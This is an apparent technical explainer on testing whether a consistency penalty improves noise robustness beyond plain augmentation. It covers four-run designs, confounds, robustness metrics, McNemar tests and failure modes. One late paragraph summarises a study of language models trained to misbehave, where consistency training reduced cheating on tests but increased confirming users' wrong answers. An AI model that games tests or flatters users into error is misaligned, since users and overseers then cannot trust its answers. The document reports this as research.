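None of the runs used plain augmentation, which trains on damaged articles with correct summaries, so the experiments can't show whether S²R² improves on it. Li and colleagues leave for future work the runs that would separate the effect of the segment penalty from that of the limit on the LoRA matrices. Until then, a simpler way to test the idea is to keep D_token and add a smooth maximum over the answer tokens, alongside label losses on both copies.

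## Testing the penalty against plain augmentation

Many of the experiments so far changed the penalty along with something else, so it is unclear which change caused the gain. Four training runs avoid most of this problem. They use the same program and differ only in the weight *a* on the noisy copy's label loss and the penalty weight λ.

| Run | Label loss on clean copy | *a* | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
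| Clean only | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Plain augmentation | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Stability training | yes | 0 | above 0 |
| Combined training | yes | 1 | above 0 |

Let N be a run's score on noisy text. Two differences matter most:

$$\text{gain from augmentation} = N_{\text{aug}} - N_{\text{clean only}}, \qquad \text{gain from the penalty} = N_{\text{comb}} - N_{\text{aug}}$$

Only the second difference isolates the effect of the penalty, but comparing stability training with plain augmentation is still useful for someone who can use only one of them.

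Namysl and colleagues did not train a model with augmentation and the penalty together. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained all four kinds of model for their news classifier, and only the run that combined the two showed that the penalty added almost nothing to augmentation.

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured the gain from augmentation for eight kinds of noise. They trained for the same number of steps with and without noisy copies and averaged the results over three seeds. The gain was larger for noise that a model easily learned to detect, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 on three data sets. How much a penalty can add to augmentation probably also varies with the kind of noise, so a result for swapped letters may not hold for missing spaces.

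### What to hold equal

Small differences between the runs can easily outweigh the effect of the penalty.

| Hold equal | Typical slip | Side it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | The penalty run uses 40 misspellings of each text, augmentation uses one | Penalty |
| Forward passes | The penalty run processes two copies per step, augmentation processes one | Penalty |
| Tuning effort | The experimenter searches for the best λ but leaves augmentation at its default settings | Penalty |
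| Tuning effort | The experimenter copies λ from another paper but tunes augmentation | Augmentation |
| Starting checkpoint | The penalty run continues from a finished model, augmentation starts from the pretrained one | Penalty |
| Noise distribution | One run trains on noise closer to the test noise | The run with the closer noise |
| Random seeds | One method reports the best of several seeds, the other a single run | The method with more attempts |

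The first mistake accounted for about a quarter of dual self-teaching's lead over augmentation in search. Comparing methods at equal computation can also be misleading if training stops too early for a slow method such as SimCut. It is safest to train each method until its validation score stops rising and also report the scores at equal computation. The clean-only run can match the others' two passes per step by processing each clean text twice.

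Unequal tuning can also exaggerate a penalty's benefit, and it is hard to spot. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) tested consistency penalties on image classification with few labeled examples. An earlier paper had reported that one such method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. When Oliver and colleagues gave the method and its baseline 1,000 tuning trials each, the error rates were 16.37% and 20.26%, so the gain shrank from 22.5 points to 3.9. They also used a different network from the earlier paper, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

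Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, compared eight models on each of five data sets. When they tuned one model on the test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 models changed rank, compared with only two when they tuned every model on the test data. Tuning every model this way still inflates the scores.

Augmentation can be tuned through *a*, the weight on noisy text. Trying as many values of *a* for augmentation as of λ for combined training gives both methods the same number of tuning runs. It also controls for the effect of extra weight on noisy text. The run with *a* = 1 and λ = 0 remains the main baseline.

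### Clean score, noisy score and agreement

Each run needs at least three measurements: its score on clean text, its score on noisy text, and how often its outputs for the clean and noisy copies agree. For a classifier, agreement is the share of items whose two copies get the same predicted class. The penalty's value is a poor substitute for agreement because training reduces it directly, and it can fall without changing any answers.

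Translation is harder to measure because two good translations can use different words. Niu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, define two measures. Let y be the reference translation, y′ the model's translation of the clean sentence and y′_δ its translation of the noisy one. TQ is a measure of translation quality such as BLEU. Then

$$\text{ROBUST} = \frac{\mathrm{TQ}(y'_\delta,\, y)}{\mathrm{TQ}(y',\, y)}, \qquad \text{CONSIS} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TQ}(y'_\delta, y')\,\mathrm{TQ}(y', y'_\delta)}{\mathrm{TQ}(y'_\delta, y') + \mathrm{TQ}(y', y'_\delta)}$$

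ROBUST is the share of translation quality that remains when the input is misspelled. CONSIS compares the outputs for the clean and misspelled input, using each in turn as the reference, so it needs no human translation. The table shows results for English-German when each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled.

| Token splits in training | BLEU, clean | BLEU, misspelled | ROBUST (%) | CONSIS |
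|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 39.70 | 29.38 | 74.0 | 60.6 |
| Kudo's random splits | 39.85 | 31.87 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| BPE-dropout | 39.65 | 33.13 | 83.6 | 70.7 |

The three models perform equally well on clean text, and ROBUST and CONSIS rank them in the same order. Across models and noise levels, the correlation between the two measures was 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. Niu and colleagues conclude that consistency can be used as a proxy for robustness when there are no reference translations.

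That conclusion may not extend to models trained with a consistency penalty. None of the models studied was trained to be consistent, and a penalty can raise consistency without improving the translations. The correlation also pools results from several noise levels. Heavier noise lowers both consistency and translation quality, so the correlation may be weaker among models tested at a single level.

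ROBUST can favor the model that translates noisy text worse. In an example from the same paper, one model falls from 40 BLEU on clean text to 38 on noisy text, while another scores 37 on both and so gets the higher ratio. The raw scores should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

Tests on synthetic noise can also be misleading. Random splits clearly helped on artificial misspellings but did not consistently help on noisy text from real users, so at least one test set should contain natural errors.

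### Two models with the same noisy score

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each. Model A, trained with plain augmentation, scores 90% on clean text and 82% on noisy text, and gives the same answer to the clean and noisy copies of an item 85% of the time. Model B, trained with both augmentation and a penalty, scores 89% on clean text and 82% on noisy text, and gives the same answer to both copies 91% of the time.

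With two classes, if a model gives different answers to the clean and noisy copies of an item, exactly one answer is right. Model A does this on 150 items. It gets 80 more items right on clean text than on noisy text, so it is right only on the clean copy for 115 items and only on the noisy copy for 35. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

| Items out of 1,000 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
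| Right on both copies | 785 | 810 |
| Right on the clean copy only | 115 | 80 |
| Right on the noisy copy only | 35 | 10 |
| Wrong on both copies | 65 | 100 |

Model B gives the same answer to the clean and misspelled versions of 60 more items than model A does, but on 35 of those the answer is wrong. Typos turn fewer of B's correct answers into wrong ones, but B also loses most of the cases where a typo happened to correct a mistake. The two effects cancel, so B is more consistent than A but no more accurate.

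Other summary measures also favor B. B scores higher on ROBUST (0.921, against 0.911 for A) only because its clean score is lower. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, count agreement only among items that the model gets right on the original copy. This excludes shared errors but still favors B, with 91.0% against 87.2% for A, because it ignores items that the model gets right only on the noisy copy. The full table of counts is more informative than any of these ratios.

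### Testing the difference item by item

Both models should answer the same noisy copies, so that each item gives a direct comparison. McNemar's test then uses only the items on which exactly one model is right. If A alone is right on b items and B alone on c, the statistic, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

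The statistic is significant at the 5% level if it is above 3.84. If the two models score equally on noisy text, then b = c, perhaps 60 items each, and there is no evidence of a difference. If the same 120 items were split 72 to 48, the statistic would be 4.41 (p = 0.036), while a split of 71 to 49 would give 3.68 (p = 0.055). Model B would therefore need to lead by about 2.4 points for the difference to be significant, or by about 3.4 points under a test that ignored the pairing.

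When the models differ on only a few items, an exact calculation is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, treats each item on which they differ as a coin toss. If the models differed on ten items and B did better on eight, the p-value would be 0.11.

The same test can compare agreement. A changes its answer on 150 items and B on 90. Even in the least favorable case for B, where no item is on both lists, the statistic is 59²/240 = 14.5, so B's greater consistency is very unlikely to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain B's lower clean score. If the two models differed on 50 clean items, split 30 to 20, the p-value would be 0.20.

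The penalty may help even if the result is nonsignificant. With 120 differing items, the 95% interval for the difference in noisy scores runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 points, and many of the gains reported for penalties would fit inside it. If the models still differ on 12% of items, a test needs about 26,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.6 points. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) mentions an ablation in which a consistency term added 0.15%. Detecting a gain of 0.15 points under the same assumptions would take over 400,000 items.

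Misspelling each test sentence several ways adds less information than it seems to, because a model that gets one version wrong tends to get the others wrong too. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles such groups by resampling whole groups rather than single items. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when testing five penalty weights on four kinds of noise, since one of the 20 comparisons should look significant by chance even if the penalty does nothing. Choosing the main comparison before looking at the test results avoids most of this problem.

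McNemar's test is also limited because it compares two trained models, not two training methods. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times per task, changing only the seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by just 0.24 points around 85%, yet two runs of the same method gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On a small entailment task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 18 points.

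Each method needs several training runs with different seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, five runs per method leave a standard error of 0.32 points on the difference, so a gain of 0.6 points would still be uncertain. Using the same seeds and noisy training copies for both methods may reduce this variation. Averaging each test item's correctness over the seeds before comparing the methods preserves the benefit of testing them on the same items.

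### Failures and their signs

The three scores are usually enough to detect a problem, but finding its cause requires examining the training losses and individual items.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse toward vague predictions | The penalty falls while the clean label loss rises and the model's confidence drops on both copies | Keep both label losses, lower λ or raise it gradually, and try a stop-gradient on the clean side |
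| Agreement on wrong answers | Agreement rises but the noisy score doesn't, and more items are wrong on both copies | Add the label loss on the noisy copy, start from a better model, or apply the penalty only where the clean prediction is right |
| Penalty too strong for clean accuracy | The clean score falls steadily as λ rises from zero | Lower λ and choose it by the average of clean and noisy validation scores |
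| Noise that changes the label | Pairs with the largest penalty turn out to have different meanings | Use fewer edits, protect digits, short words and negations, and remove bad pairs |
| Penalty falls on validation data but not on new data | Agreement improves on familiar typos but not on natural errors or new tasks | Train on more varied noise and texts, and choose settings on a kind of noise left out of training |

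Huang and colleagues observed collapse in an image experiment. They penalized the absolute difference between the two copies' label losses, and at large weights the classifier did no better than guessing. Their alternative penalty is (√ℓ(x, y) − √ℓ(x′, y′))², where ℓ is the label loss and y′ is the label of the altered copy x′. It equals 0.153 for losses of 0.1 and 0.5 but only 0.018 for losses of 2.0 and 2.4, although the absolute difference is 0.4 in both cases. The penalty therefore stays weak until the model has learned something, much as it does when λ rises gradually. The best weights in their experiments ranged from 0.2 to 100, so a weight chosen for another task may be far off.

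The same experiment also tested alterations that change the label, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down and labeling it a 9. A KL penalty still pulled the predictions for the original and altered images together, and accuracy fell as the penalty's weight grew. A penalty on the losses avoids this conflict because it compares how well each copy fits its own label. However, it requires knowing the new label, which is rarely possible when a random typo changes the meaning of a text, so removing the pair is simpler for typos.

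Models often give the same wrong answer to different versions of a question, even without a consistency penalty. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, with changes such as reordered options and paraphrases. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version. Inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong, so inconsistency has some value as a warning sign, but checking for it can't reveal errors that a model makes every time.

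Training for consistency can make such errors more common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods to language models that had first been trained to misbehave. The methods tended to reduce cheating on tests but increased the tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer. Most of the methods trained on answers that the model had generated and then selected or refined. A control run that trained on generated answers without selecting among them reproduced much of the reduction in unstable bad behavior. This control, like plain augmentation in the four-run design, measured how much of the effect occurred without the component thought to cause it.

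In language models, PPCL made answers more alike on familiar tasks but not on unseen ones. Augmentation can also fail to generalize. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, training an encoder on character noise helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected it just as well against character noise as training on character noise alone, and kept its robustness to word-level changes. Mixed noise is therefore a sensible default for both the penalty and plain augmentation.

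### A shared catalogue of perturbations

Noise rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers usually write their own typo generators. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers a common set of 68 perturbations in 11 families, including random typos, keyboard slips, missing apostrophes, and split or merged words. Each has a name and fixed parameters. All except those that call a language model produce the same output given the same text, parameters and seed.

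A study that uses the catalogue can report its noise exactly by giving the software version and the name, parameters and seed of each perturbation. Someone else can later train a run that the study left out and test it on identical text. Training should use different seeds from testing, and a new seed for each pass through the data.

An edit from the catalogue may not preserve the answer. In Tran's test, a language model judged that 74% of word-level edits, which include typos, preserved the text's meaning. That figure comes from six original texts, so it is weak evidence about any particular data set. Some entries replace a word with another real word, such as "their" with "there". In an early test, these swaps changed about fifty answers per model but left average accuracy almost unchanged, so publishing only the average would have hidden the changes.
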